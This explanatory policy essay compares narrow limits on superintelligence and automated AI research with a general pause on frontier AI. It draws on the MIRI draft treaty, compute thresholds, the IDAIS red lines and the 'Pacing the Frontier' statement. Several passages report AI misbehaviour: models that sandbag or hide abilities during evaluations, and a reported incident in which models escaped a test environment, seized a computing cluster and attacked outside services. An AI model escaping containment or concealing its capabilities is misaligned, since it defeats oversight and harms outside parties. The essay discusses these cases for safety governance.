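# Restraining superintelligence and automated AI research instead of all frontier AI

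## What a narrow limit would restrict and what it would leave alone

A narrow limit on artificial intelligence (AI) restricts only the developments that its supporters consider most dangerous. The usual targets are superintelligence (AI that outperforms the best humans at virtually all mental tasks), AI research done by AI systems, and a loop in which AI builds better AI. Chatbots, coding tools, drug discovery and many new models would stay unrestricted. A public statement of October 2025 called for a ban on superintelligence alone, and in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the US government to help develop ways to deliberately control the speed of automated AI development. The main alternative is a general pause on frontier AI, which would cover the most capable general-purpose models of the day, whatever their use. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*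 (2026) records calls for restrictions on superintelligence, a worldwide moratorium on frontier AI, or both.

### How companies build and sell frontier AI

Building a frontier model takes computing power ("compute"), data, and algorithms, the methods that turn the first two into a working system. The model is a very large network of numbers, which training adjusts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by more than 100 independent experts, divides training into two main stages. In pre-training, the developer feeds the network billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or audio, over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, the developer refines the result with further examples, and rewards the model for answers that people prefer or that a computer confirms are correct, as in mathematics and code. The usual measure of a training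 run's size is its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP.

A finished model earns money when people use it. This use, called inference, also requires chips, and newer "reasoning" models need more of them per question because they work through intermediate steps before answering.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes four activities in AI research: coming up with ideas and ranking them, designing experiments (mostly writing code and gathering data), running the experiments, and analysing the results, which then lead to new ideas. Researchers usually test ideas in small experiments and try the promising ones in larger runs. Most of the computing is used for this exploration. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, with only about $500 million going to the final training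 runs behind released models. The estimate covers one company in one year, and it does not count rehearsals ("derisking runs") as final runs. If the proportion is close to typical, inspectors who looked only at final runs would miss about nine tenths of the computing used for AI research and development.

Research and paying customers also compete for chips. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has told investors that demand for compute has historically exceeded its capacity and that it is "first and foremost a research lab". *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) infers that Anthropic values a unit of compute used for research above the revenue it would earn from customers. If so, a limit on research would hurt the company, but it would also free chips that buyers are already waiting for.

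### Superintelligence, automated research and the loop

A narrow limit could target superintelligence, automated AI research or recursive self-improvement. These are easy to confuse, and a rule about one might not cover the others. Superintelligence is a level of ability. (The US administration has lately used "Super Intelligence" as its name for all AI.) In automated AI research, AI systems design, run and judge the experiments that produce better AI. Chan and colleagues treat this as a question of degree, from a model that suggests hypotheses to teams of artificial researchers that do everything. The research is fully automated when no human needs to contribute. Recursive self-improvement is a feedback loop in which AI builds better AI, which then improves AI faster. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, uses the term for a system that could design and develop its own successor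 with full autonomy.

A system can automate research without being superhuman at everything. In work that Anthropic published in April 2026, its researchers gave a group of Claude agents (models that can use tools and pursue a goal over many steps) an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using roughly $18,000 of compute, and designed every experiment themselves. They did most of the research project without being superintelligent, though people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

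Full automation might not set off a fast loop, either. In an August 2026 report, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, acknowledges that progress might only stay on its current trend. Data could run short, or gains on problems with checkable answers might not carry over to messier work.

Fully automated research could be much faster than mostly automated research. Anthropic points to Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the speed of the whole. If AI did 90% of the research work instantly and people did the remaining 10% at their old pace, research would go ten times faster, and even a better AI could not push it beyond that. At 99%, the limit would be a hundred times. If people did none of the work, this limit would disappear, and Anthropic expects that the supply of compute or the discovery of more efficient algorithms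 would then set the pace.

### Good's intelligence explosion

The idea of the loop goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design still better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* quotes this argument. Good favoured building the machine, and his abstract opens with the claim that human survival depends on building it early.

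Good's machine has to beat people at everything before the loop starts, because its skill at design follows from its general superiority. In the present-day version, a system needs only to be skilled at AI research. Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research non-profit, told Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* that perhaps only "double digits" of top human researchers drive the biggest innovations today. A company with an AI researcher of that standard could run thousands or millions of copies. On this account, the loop could begin well before superintelligence and lead to it.

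Good was too confident when he wrote that the intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Even if a machine can design a better machine, the next improvement may be harder than the last, or testing it may be delayed by a lack of chips. Chan and colleagues list compute shortages and the difficulty of fitting AI into real organisations among the factors that could dampen the acceleration, though they think at least some speed-up is plausible.

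### Why restrain only these steps

One argument for a narrow limit is that most of the feared harm would come through automated AI research. Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* calls the ability to do AI research the most worrying capability, because faster AI progress makes every other problem worse. If AI systems rapidly speed up the development of better ones, developers pass quickly from systems that are easy to control to a superintelligence that may be very hard to control. Governments have little time to respond to a rush of new technologies, and a small lead over rivals can become decisive. Without this feedback loop, most of these problems would still arise, but more slowly and in a more manageable order.

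IFP is also concerned that as AI takes over the research, fewer people will be in a position to notice when something has gone wrong. Chan and colleagues explain that automated researchers can produce more code and decisions than people can review, and that the people who remain may lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot errors. They also list ways automation could help oversight, such as the extensive logs AI systems leave and the possibility of monitoring them continuously, which human staff would not accept. The extreme case of failed oversight is loss of control, where AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it.

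Beren (2026), in *Many Benefits of AGI Could Still Be Realized In A Pause*, takes this argument furthest, and too far, in claiming that almost everything apart from automated AI research is safe, including almost all scientific discovery. IFP cites research in which existing models designed functional viral genomes and significantly outperformed human virologists at troubleshooting laboratory protocols. It also describes a July 2026 incident in which unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment, took over a company computing cluster and attacked outside services. None of that required fully automated research. Forethought itself lists engineered pathogens alongside AI research among the things to restrict. A narrow limit would therefore need separate rules beside it, at least for biological and cyber weapons.

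The other argument is that rivals may agree more readily to a narrow limit because they would give up less. Forethought points out that companies could keep doing cutting-edge research and profiting from it. Countries outside the agreement would still get many advanced capabilities, so they would have less reason to build a competing industry and more to lose by upsetting the arrangement.

An example in Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* helps show why the size of the sacrifice matters. (Carlsmith works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity.) In the example, a country that builds superintelligence alone faces a 50% chance of human extinction and a 50% chance of a world order on its own terms. If its rival builds it first, the chance of extinction is 60%, and otherwise the rival sets the terms. If neither rushes, the chance of extinction falls to 10%,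 and otherwise the resulting order is somewhere in between. Carlsmith doesn't assign values to these outcomes, but if a country scores an order on its own terms as 1 and extinction as 0, rushing alone is worth 0.5 and mutual restraint is worth 0.9 times the value of the in-between order. A country that expects its rival to hold back should then hold back too if it values the in-between order above about 0.56.

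This makes the situation closer to a stag hunt, where each side wants to cooperate if the other will, than to a prisoner's dilemma, where each side gains by defecting whatever the other does. A narrow limit would make cooperation more likely because both countries could hold back and still keep the medicine, software and economic growth that ordinary AI brings. It would not persuade a government that thinks the risk is imaginary, and Carlsmith concedes that such a government may rush ahead regardless.

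### How a general pause differs

*The Closing Window* (2026) describes what broad restraint might involve. States would ban training runs above a set amount of compute, track new chips so that only monitored data centres receive them, and restrict research that makes general-purpose AI more capable. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that companies could still serve existing models under an agreement of this kind. Supporters of broad and narrow limits disagree mainly over new models and research by people.

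Narrow proposals also differ from one another. Forethought would restrict very large training runs aimed at AI that can meaningfully automate AI research or chip design, or produce other potentially catastrophic technologies. IFP would restrict automated research itself. Once that research passed a risk threshold, the government would encourage companies to move chips and staff into inference, new applications or safety work. Under IFP's approach, the same model could be within the limit or over it, depending on the work its owner gives it.

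| Activity | General pause | Limit on making certain models | Limit on automated research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling existing models | Free, with monitoring if dangerous systems exist | Free | Encouraged |
| A very large training run for cancer screening | Banned above the compute cap | Free, or free with a permit | Encouraged |
| A very large training run for AI that automates AI research | Banned above the compute cap | Reserved for an international project | Depends on the threshold |
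| People researching better general-purpose methods | Restricted | Free | Free |
| AI agents doing a company's own AI research | Restricted | Free if the model itself is legal | Limited above the threshold |

IFP's case rests partly on the fear that politicians might ban new data centres if serious harm appeared and nobody had a plan. Such a ban would slow dangerous research but also deprive everyone else of computing. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, felipecalerof also rejects data-centre moratoriums, along with taxes on AI usage and six-month training pauses, and prefers a hard cap on the compute that companies may spend on internal research, with a progressive tax below the cap.

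A general pause does have support inside the industry. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that it would expect to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (Center for American Progress, 2026) reports that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, dismissed the idea that September on the ground that "the Chinese won't pause". A narrow limit does not remove this objection about reciprocity. It only reduces what a country gives up to find out whether the other side would agree.

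### What a narrow limit has to get right

Negotiators would first have to define what the limit covers. Forethought offers no exact definition and thinks the rule could be enforced without one, just as financial fraud is illegal even though no law can list every form of it. That seems reasonable for a handful of companies under one legal system, but two rival governments with no shared court would probably need a more precise definition.

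The limit might also fail to slow the dangerous work if models learn to do AI research as a by-product of training for ordinary programming. Forethought worries too that third parties could give a permitted model prohibited abilities with some further training. Beren is more hopeful, because AI progress is "intensely spiky" and depends heavily on the data and practice tasks that companies pay for. On that view, a company could decline to buy data and tasks that teach AI research.

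Each side would need to check whether the other was complying. Anthropic considers training runs far easier to hide than missile silos, and notes that whoever continued in secret could take the lead. Goldstein (2026) argues in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* that nobody could enforce even a general pause without monitoring the chip supply chain. A narrow limit is likely to be even harder to enforce, because permitted and forbidden work could run in the same data centre, and inspectors would have to tell customer service, safety research and capability research apart.

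IFP thinks slowing the frontier could delay benefits such as faster growth and new cures. It therefore wants near-term measures to have few downsides, or to be useful for other reasons, even if automated research never proves dangerous. It also wants them to avoid penalising the more cautious companies and countries.

The remaining problem is that rivals could keep accumulating chips, researchers and models just short of the prohibited capability, until each could reach it quickly. Arms-control specialists call the time this last step would take the breakout time. If it shrank to a few weeks, each government would have good reason to fear that the other had already started, and good reason to start first.

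## Limits defined by superintelligence itself or by computing power

The shortest way to write a narrow limit is to name what nobody may build. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, signed by scientists and public figures in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, not to be lifted until scientists broadly agree that it will be done "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. The preamble defines superintelligence by its ability to outperform people and acknowledges that other AI tools may bring great health and prosperity. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists Hinton, a pioneer of the field, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, among the signatories. By July 2026 the statement had 71,390 signatures.

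The signatories did not say who would judge either condition. A survey could roughly measure public buy-in. TheZvi reports in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that the organisers' own polling found 64% agreement with the statement and 5% support for the status quo. Scientific consensus is harder to measure, because researchers would have to agree about the safety of a machine none of them had seen.

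The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, published a month earlier by another group, is broader and vaguer. It urges governments to reach an international agreement on "clear and verifiable red lines" by the end of 2026, with robust enforcement. It mentions dangers from engineered pandemics to mass unemployment, and says the lines should build on existing global frameworks and companies' voluntary commitments. It does not specify any red lines, so governments would have to decide whether superintelligence should be one, and then write the rule.

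### What a test can show about a model

To enforce a ban on a result, someone has to be able to recognise the result. Testing is the obvious method, but a test can only show that a model can do something, not that it cannot.

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a set of cybersecurity tests in which GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, a common type of memory error. A project called Naptime then gave the same model better scaffolding, meaning the tools and instructions that surround it. Without retraining, the model exploited 71% of the overflows on the first attempt, and all of them when it could try several times. A regulator who had treated 5% as the model's maximum would have underestimated its success rate by a factor of twenty.

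A low score can also mean that the model is holding back. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) formalizes the problem by describing each system in terms of the inputs it can tell apart. Suppose an examiner shows a model two programs, one of which has a subtle flaw. A model that cannot see the difference must treat them alike, while a model that can see it may answer correctly or pretend not to see it. Barring luck, a right answer therefore proves that the model can see the difference, but a wrong answer does not prove that it can't. The examiner, whether human or AI, also cannot test for distinctions that it cannot see.

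Extra training can sometimes reveal a model's hidden abilities. But Barnett and Thiergart point out that this requires examples of the skill, and nobody has examples of skills that humans lack. The method therefore stops working at about the level where a test for superintelligence would have to start.

Predicting what the next model will be able to do is harder still. Developers usually look for precursor capabilities, which are weaker skills they expect to appear before the dangerous ones. But a dangerous skill may appear together with its precursor, or so soon afterward that it arrives before the next scheduled test. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations can show the latest point at which somebody must act. If the ban is on superintelligence itself, that point comes once the banned system exists.

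Testing is still useful. If a model keeps failing at ordinary office work after months of serious effort to get the best out of it, it is very probably not superintelligent, and a regulator could reasonably act on that. But the regulator could be less and less confident in such judgments as models approached superintelligence, which is when it would most need to be.

### A rule that applies too late

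*The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* raises a legal objection to proposed bans on artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people in every area) that define AGI as whatever could lead to human extinction. A court could apply such a rule only after extinction, when no courts would exist.

In *What could a policy banning AGI look like*, TsviBT asked whether a vague definition is a dealbreaker, given that laws often use vague definitions. The lawyer answers that society survives a judge who confuses murder with manslaughter, but might not survive a mistaken ruling on AI. Companies would also go as far as a vague rule let them, as multinationals do with tax, especially if the only penalty were a fine. The lawyer guesses that multinationals get away with about 80% of what tax law was meant to prevent.

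This problem applies less to the October statement than to the proposals the lawyer had in mind, because the statement defines superintelligence by ability, and someone could in principle observe that ability before any catastrophe. But it gives developers no more guidance before a training run, because the run's legality would still depend on what the resulting model could do.

The lawyer would rather ban measurable precursors, as nuclear arms control does. Its rules use thresholds such as 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of highly enriched uranium, or a missile that can carry 500 kg for 300 km. For AI, the lawyer suggests abilities such as copying itself without help or systematic deception, but only as illustrations. Inspectors can weigh plutonium, but a test for deception has all the weaknesses that Barnett and Thiergart describe. The lawyer also predicts that policymakers left to themselves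 will choose computing power because it is easy to measure, and that companies will then find ways around the limit.

Supporters of the October statement can reply that it is not a draft law. Its stated purpose is to show how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence, and working rules can follow once governments accept the aim. Miotti (2026), who runs the campaign group ControlAI, takes this approach in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, proposing to ban superintelligence and enforce the ban through the chips and data centres that any attempt would need.

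Some treaties ban a thing by describing it. One international protocol, for example, forbids laser weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness. That works because designers know when they are making a blinding weapon, whereas a company could train a superintelligence without knowing beforehand that it would be one.

The reply defends the statement well, but it also limits what the signatures prove. A person could sign to stop a machine that does not exist yet, and later find that the rule used in practice covers models already on sale.

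### The draft agreement from MIRI

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) proposes the most detailed working rule. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley which believes that superintelligence built with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe. The draft agreement is meant to show what the prohibition in the October statement could look like in practice. The United States and China would lead it, and other countries would join.

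The draft does ban artificial superintelligence itself, which it defines as any AI superhuman enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could apply that definition, so the draft presumes that anyone who breaks the agreement's limits on training without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence, without requiring proof of what the model would have become.

The authors would have preferred limits based on what a model can do. They use computing power because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, while the number of operations is fairly easy to define and count.

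| Type of training | Rule in the MIRI draft |
|---|---|
| New model, below 10^22 FLOP | Free, with no report |
| New model, from 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance report and approval, approved techniques only |
| New model, above 10^24 FLOP | Banned, apart from authorised exceptions |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |

A developer in the middle band would have to hand over its training code, give officials supervised access to its data, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Either country could therefore block a medium-sized model in the other. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version with the same numbers, was less strict, since a model counted as approved if the international agency did not respond within 30 days. The exceptions could cover self-driving vehicles, medical technology and safety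 evaluations, even above 10^24.

Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need around a week to perform 10^22 operations. At the same speed, 10^24 would take about two years. The draft would move any larger group of chips into monitored facilities, so that nobody could quickly reach the banned amount of computation outside them.

Companies could keep running the models they already have, partly because many of them cannot be recalled. As of mid-2025, there were between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP, and developers had released many of them for anyone to download. Large changes to these models take large amounts of computing, which the post-training limit is meant to cover.

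The draft also restricts research into better methods for training general-purpose models, ways to spread training across unmonitored sites, more efficient AI chips, and advances in making such chips. An international office would sort this work into research that it monitors and research that nobody may do, fund, publish or teach. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would stay unrestricted as long as it did not make AI more capable in general.

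The research limits raise the problem of defining superintelligence again. They restrict training methods that would significantly increase capabilities "toward superintelligent performance" or dramatically cut the computing needed to get there. No one can measure this directly, and the draft leaves the boundary to the office, whose rulings either government could veto. Developers can plan around the computing limits because they are numerical, but they would have to ask the office whether the research limits cover a particular method.

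### Which products could not be retrained

Epoch AI has estimated the training compute of many commercial models and rated its confidence in each estimate. The table compares some of those estimates with the ban's threshold of 10^24. The figures for DeepSeek-V3 and gpt-oss-120B, which anyone can download, come from Scher and colleagues.

| Model | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of the 10^24 ban | Confidence |
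|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3 × 10^24 | 3 | not graded |
| gpt-oss-120B | 5 × 10^24 | 5 | not graded |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 21 | low-precision |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.6 × 10^25 | 36 | low-precision |
| GPT-4o | 3.8 × 10^25 | 38 | low-precision |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 38 | high-precision |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10^25 | 64 | low-precision |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 | 150 | speculative |
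| Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 460 | high-precision |

The draft would bar anyone from repeating any of these training runs. The largest run that Epoch AI knew of, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 500 times the limit. The smallest Llama 3 model, at 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, is one of the few language models for which Epoch AI lists a figure that would fit under the limit, and training it would still need approval from both countries' inspectors.

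Errors in the estimates do not change this conclusion much. When a developer publishes too little information, Epoch AI estimates a model's compute from its test scores. On models with known compute, these estimates were typically off by a factor of 2.2, with errors of up to a factor of 5 plausible. If the figure for GPT-4o were five times too high, the model would still have used more than seven times the permitted amount.

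Scher and colleagues describe many near-frontier models as only slightly above their limit. This is fair for the efficient downloadable models they have in mind, such as gpt-oss-120B, but misleading for the American companies' flagship models, which by mid-2025 were already one or two orders of magnitude above the limit and, in Grok's case, closer to three.

Companies could make limited updates to old models. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token of text (a token is a word or a piece of one). For Llama 3.1-405B, which has 405 billion parameters, the post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP would cover about 41 billion tokens. By the same rule, the original training run covered nearly 16 trillion. The limit would leave plenty of room to adapt the model to a customer's documents or correct a recurring fault. But 41 billion tokens is only about a quarter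 of one percent of the original total, so the owner could not keep retraining the model extensively to keep it up to date.

The table overstates the loss in one respect, because a company would not have to repeat GPT-4's training run to get a model as good as GPT-4. If better methods cut the computing required by a factor of three each year, the rate Scher and colleagues use, a model equal to GPT-4 would have needed about 8 × 10^23 FLOP by March 2026, three years after GPT-4's release. That is just under the limit, so a company could probably build such a model legally if inspectors approved its methods, but it could not build a replacement for its current flagship.

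Existing models would also keep improving, even if nobody trained them further. GPT-4 Turbo's score on buffer overflow tests rose from 5% to 100% with no change to its parameters. The draft partly covers such improvements, since its research restrictions extend to better algorithms for running models. But its list of methods for creating frontier models does not include prompting, and it is hard to see how an inspector would tell clever prompts from restricted research.

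### Whether this is still a narrow limit

The draft is fairly narrow for people who only use AI. Chatbots and coding tools would keep working, and researchers could continue with AI for specific tasks. But it amounts to a strict general pause for developers of general-purpose AI, because the limit is well below the models that companies sold in 2023. The chip restrictions also cover the semiconductor industry, where even a more efficient design could break the rules.

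The authors accept that the agreement would forgo beneficial AI capabilities, give up the American lead, and impose costs on industry and financial markets. They think the agreement is worthwhile because they consider even a 10% chance of human extinction unacceptable and believe AI developers are not on course to learn to control superintelligence in time. A reader who accepts both premises can easily justify the agreement's breadth. But the draft shows that stopping superintelligence with a computing limit would also substantially restrict ordinary commercial AI.

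Some past treaties set limits below what the parties already had. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required the United States and other powers to scrap dozens of large warships, and the 1991 START treaty required the two nuclear superpowers to phase out thousands of warheads. Scher and colleagues also cite the 1974 treaty that capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, because agreeing on a number avoids disputes over definitions. But while a kiloton is a fixed amount of explosive energy, the capability that a given number of FLOP can produce changes over time.

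### Why its authors think a looser limit would fail

The most obvious way to narrow the draft would be to set the ban's threshold above the computing used to train models already on sale. A limit of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would let every company repeat every run in the table. Scher and colleagues reject this partly because nobody knows how much computing it takes to reach a dangerous level, and setting the limit too high could be disastrous. They also argue that better algorithms would allow increasingly capable models under the same limit.

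If training efficiency tripled every year, as assumed, a run at the 5 × 10^26 FLOP limit would in four years be as productive as a run 81 times larger today. The strict limit would also weaken. If research continued freely, a developer could match Grok 4 within 10^24 FLOP in a little under six years. The proposal therefore does not rely on a computing limit alone.

Their rate may be too low. It matches a widely used estimate, set out in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), that the computing needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months between 2012 and 2023. The uncertainty range is 4.5 to 14.3 months, or efficiency gains of about 6.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combines results from many tests into one scale, gives a central estimate of 6-fold a year, and 9-fold among the most efficient models, with a range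 from 3 to 40. At 6-fold a year, the six years would fall to about three and a half.

Regulators could lower the limit each year to keep pace, as the draft allows its technical body to do. But they would have to monitor ever smaller groups of chips. If the size that needs monitoring falls threefold a year from 16 H100s, it drops below a single H100 after three years. MIRI's *Summary* puts an H100 at 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so after four years the rules would start to cover home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try. Miotti similarly worries that within a few years the resources needed for superintelligence could become too small to monitor.

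Some evidence suggests that the slide towards home computers would be slower than this. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports that efficiency gains from better algorithms depend heavily on the size of the training run. Over ten years, algorithms are thought to have become about 22,000 times more efficient at very large scales, but perhaps only 20 times more efficient at 10^16 FLOP, which is less than chips improved over such a period. Small machines have therefore benefited much less than the averages imply. However, 10^16 FLOP is a hundred million times below the draft's ban, so the finding is little reassurance about runs between 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP, where efficiency gains matter for the limit.

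The same work supports another fear of Scher and colleagues, that a computing limit might hold for years and then fail almost at once, with little warning, if progress comes mainly in rare jumps. At the scale of 2023 models, 72% of the measured gains (on a logarithmic scale) came from switching from an older type of network to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Scher and colleagues add that an entirely different approach to AI might need far less computing than present methods.

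These arguments are good reasons to doubt that a fixed, looser limit would last, but one that held for two or three years could still delay the largest training runs while governments worked on something better. The draft's restrictions on research would also be the hardest part to define and to defend politically. Someone less sure than MIRI that catastrophe is the likely outcome might reasonably accept a looser limit for the sake of the delay.

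Both versions have become weaker since the draft appeared, because training compute has become an even less reliable guide to what a model can do. GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*. A limit set between the two would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the newer GPT-5. Reasoning models also owe part of their ability to extra inference, which does not count as training.

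A more serious problem is that the draft assumes running existing models is fairly safe. In August 2025, it said those models did not obviously seem capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence by much. It warned that once a model could substantially automate AI development, the rules would have to cover inference as well as training, which would be more invasive. Agents like the ones that outperformed two human researchers at Anthropic in April 2026 could look for better algorithms without starting a training run above 10^22 FLOP. The computing limits would not cover that work, and the research ban could be enforced only if somebody found out what the agents were doing.

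## Limits defined by how much AI research is done by AI

A limit on automated AI research would cover agents that look for better algorithms, however few chips they used. Whoever writes such a rule has to decide how much of the research people must still do, and how to measure their share.

### The Beijing red line

Scientists from China and other countries proposed an early version of this limit in March 2024, at a Beijing meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). The first of five red lines in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) rules out any AI system that can copy or improve itself without "explicit human approval and assistance". The rule also covers creating new systems of similar or greater ability, so a company could not avoid it by calling the improved system a successor.

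The scientists did not specify who must approve, how often, or how much that person has to understand. A research director could approve a month's work by ten thousand agents with one signature, and every improvement they made would comply. The word "assistance" implies that a person has to contribute something, but choosing the problem might be enough. On that reading, the Claude agents that Anthropic tested in April 2026 probably stayed within the red line, since people had chosen their problem. The wording is much better suited to an AI system that escapes its developer than to a developer that wants to automate its research.

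The red line is far stricter if it is read as a limit on what a system is able to do. A good coding agent with access to chips and its own parameters may be able to start a training run without asking anyone, and the developer would have to show that it couldn't. IDAIS puts the burden of proof on developers, who should offer rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. It also calls on governments to register models and training runs above certain thresholds of compute or capability. Under a follow-up text, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, developers would have to convince the authorities in their own country. Each authority would decide for itself what counts as approval, and the American and Chinese authorities might decide differently.

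### "Pacing the Frontier" and the calls that followed

By 2026 many people inside the companies worried less about AI improving itself without permission than about competition pushing companies to give that permission too freely. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment, employees of rival companies published a joint statement, "Pacing the Frontier" (reprinted in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build "technical and governance tools" to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They argued that companies could be close to automating AI research, that progress might then become too fast for anyone to understand or control the results, and that competition keeps any company or country from slowing down alone.

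The signatories asked for the means to slow down, but not for anyone to use them yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The idea had been public since June, when Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark compared the situation to driving a car with a gas pedal and no brake (Quartz, 2026).

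A copy of the launch-day list, *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. The signatories included 533 employees of Anthropic, 330 of OpenAI, 191 of Google and 62 of Meta. The count later reached 1,324, according to Willison. Signatories were a small minority of each company's workforce. A rough tally quoted by Mowshowitz, based on LinkedIn headcounts, put them at 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's AI staff. But they included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement as companies. Mowshowitz found xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, conspicuously missing.

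OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon went further, saying that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society has time to harden itself (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). On 4 September, the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws urged the companies to coordinate in a letter (New York State Assembly, 2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, thought that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue at full speed for much longer. He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the companies shared safety standards (Sloan, *Pacing consensus*, 2026).

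On 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models' capabilities. He set out a three-part plan, but Anthropic committed itself unilaterally only to the first part, bringing in outside evaluators (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’*). Altman promised that OpenAI would match this commitment (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). Amodei also wanted an antitrust waiver so that American companies could coordinate legally. Within nine hours, the four biggest AI labs had all endorsed a slower pace (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*).

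The July signatories wanted a way to control automated AI development, while Amodei wanted capabilities to improve more slowly, whatever the cause. A company could slow either automated development or capability gains without slowing the other. It might stop using research agents but buy twice as many chips, or keep the agents and have them work on safety instead of capabilities.

### Whether "pacing" is too vague to bind anyone

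The word "pacing" could mean anything from a few weeks' delay to an indefinite ban, and the signatories' views varied about as widely. In the comments Mowshowitz collected, Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought the world might urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban, while a colleague who goes by viemccoy signed but opposed stopping. Nate Soares of MIRI objected that the statement's wording hides such differences. The public can take "emerging risks" to mean models that break into other companies' computers, while a signatory may be thinking of machines that replace humanity.

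Mowshowitz replies that the ambiguity is deliberate, because a blunter text would have attracted fewer and less senior signatories. He adds that people can agree to create a way to restrain AI development without agreeing on when to use it. This is a good defence of a statement that asks only for preparation, though Mowshowitz would have preferred stronger wording.

The defence is weaker for the September calls. A promise to go slower is hard to break if it doesn't say slower than what. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's October prospectus to mean that the company will accept embedded evaluators but will not slow down alone, and that its core business plan is "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement. This position is consistent with the calls, since Anthropic has always argued that one company cannot slow down by itself. But it means that any definition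 strict enough to have an effect would restrict what Anthropic is telling investors it needs to do.

### The Institute for Progress design

IFP also calls the term vague and, in its August 2026 report, tries to turn it into a procedure. The first step is to name the automated research activities likely to pose severe risks. These might be projects that exceed a certain speed or aim at particular capabilities.

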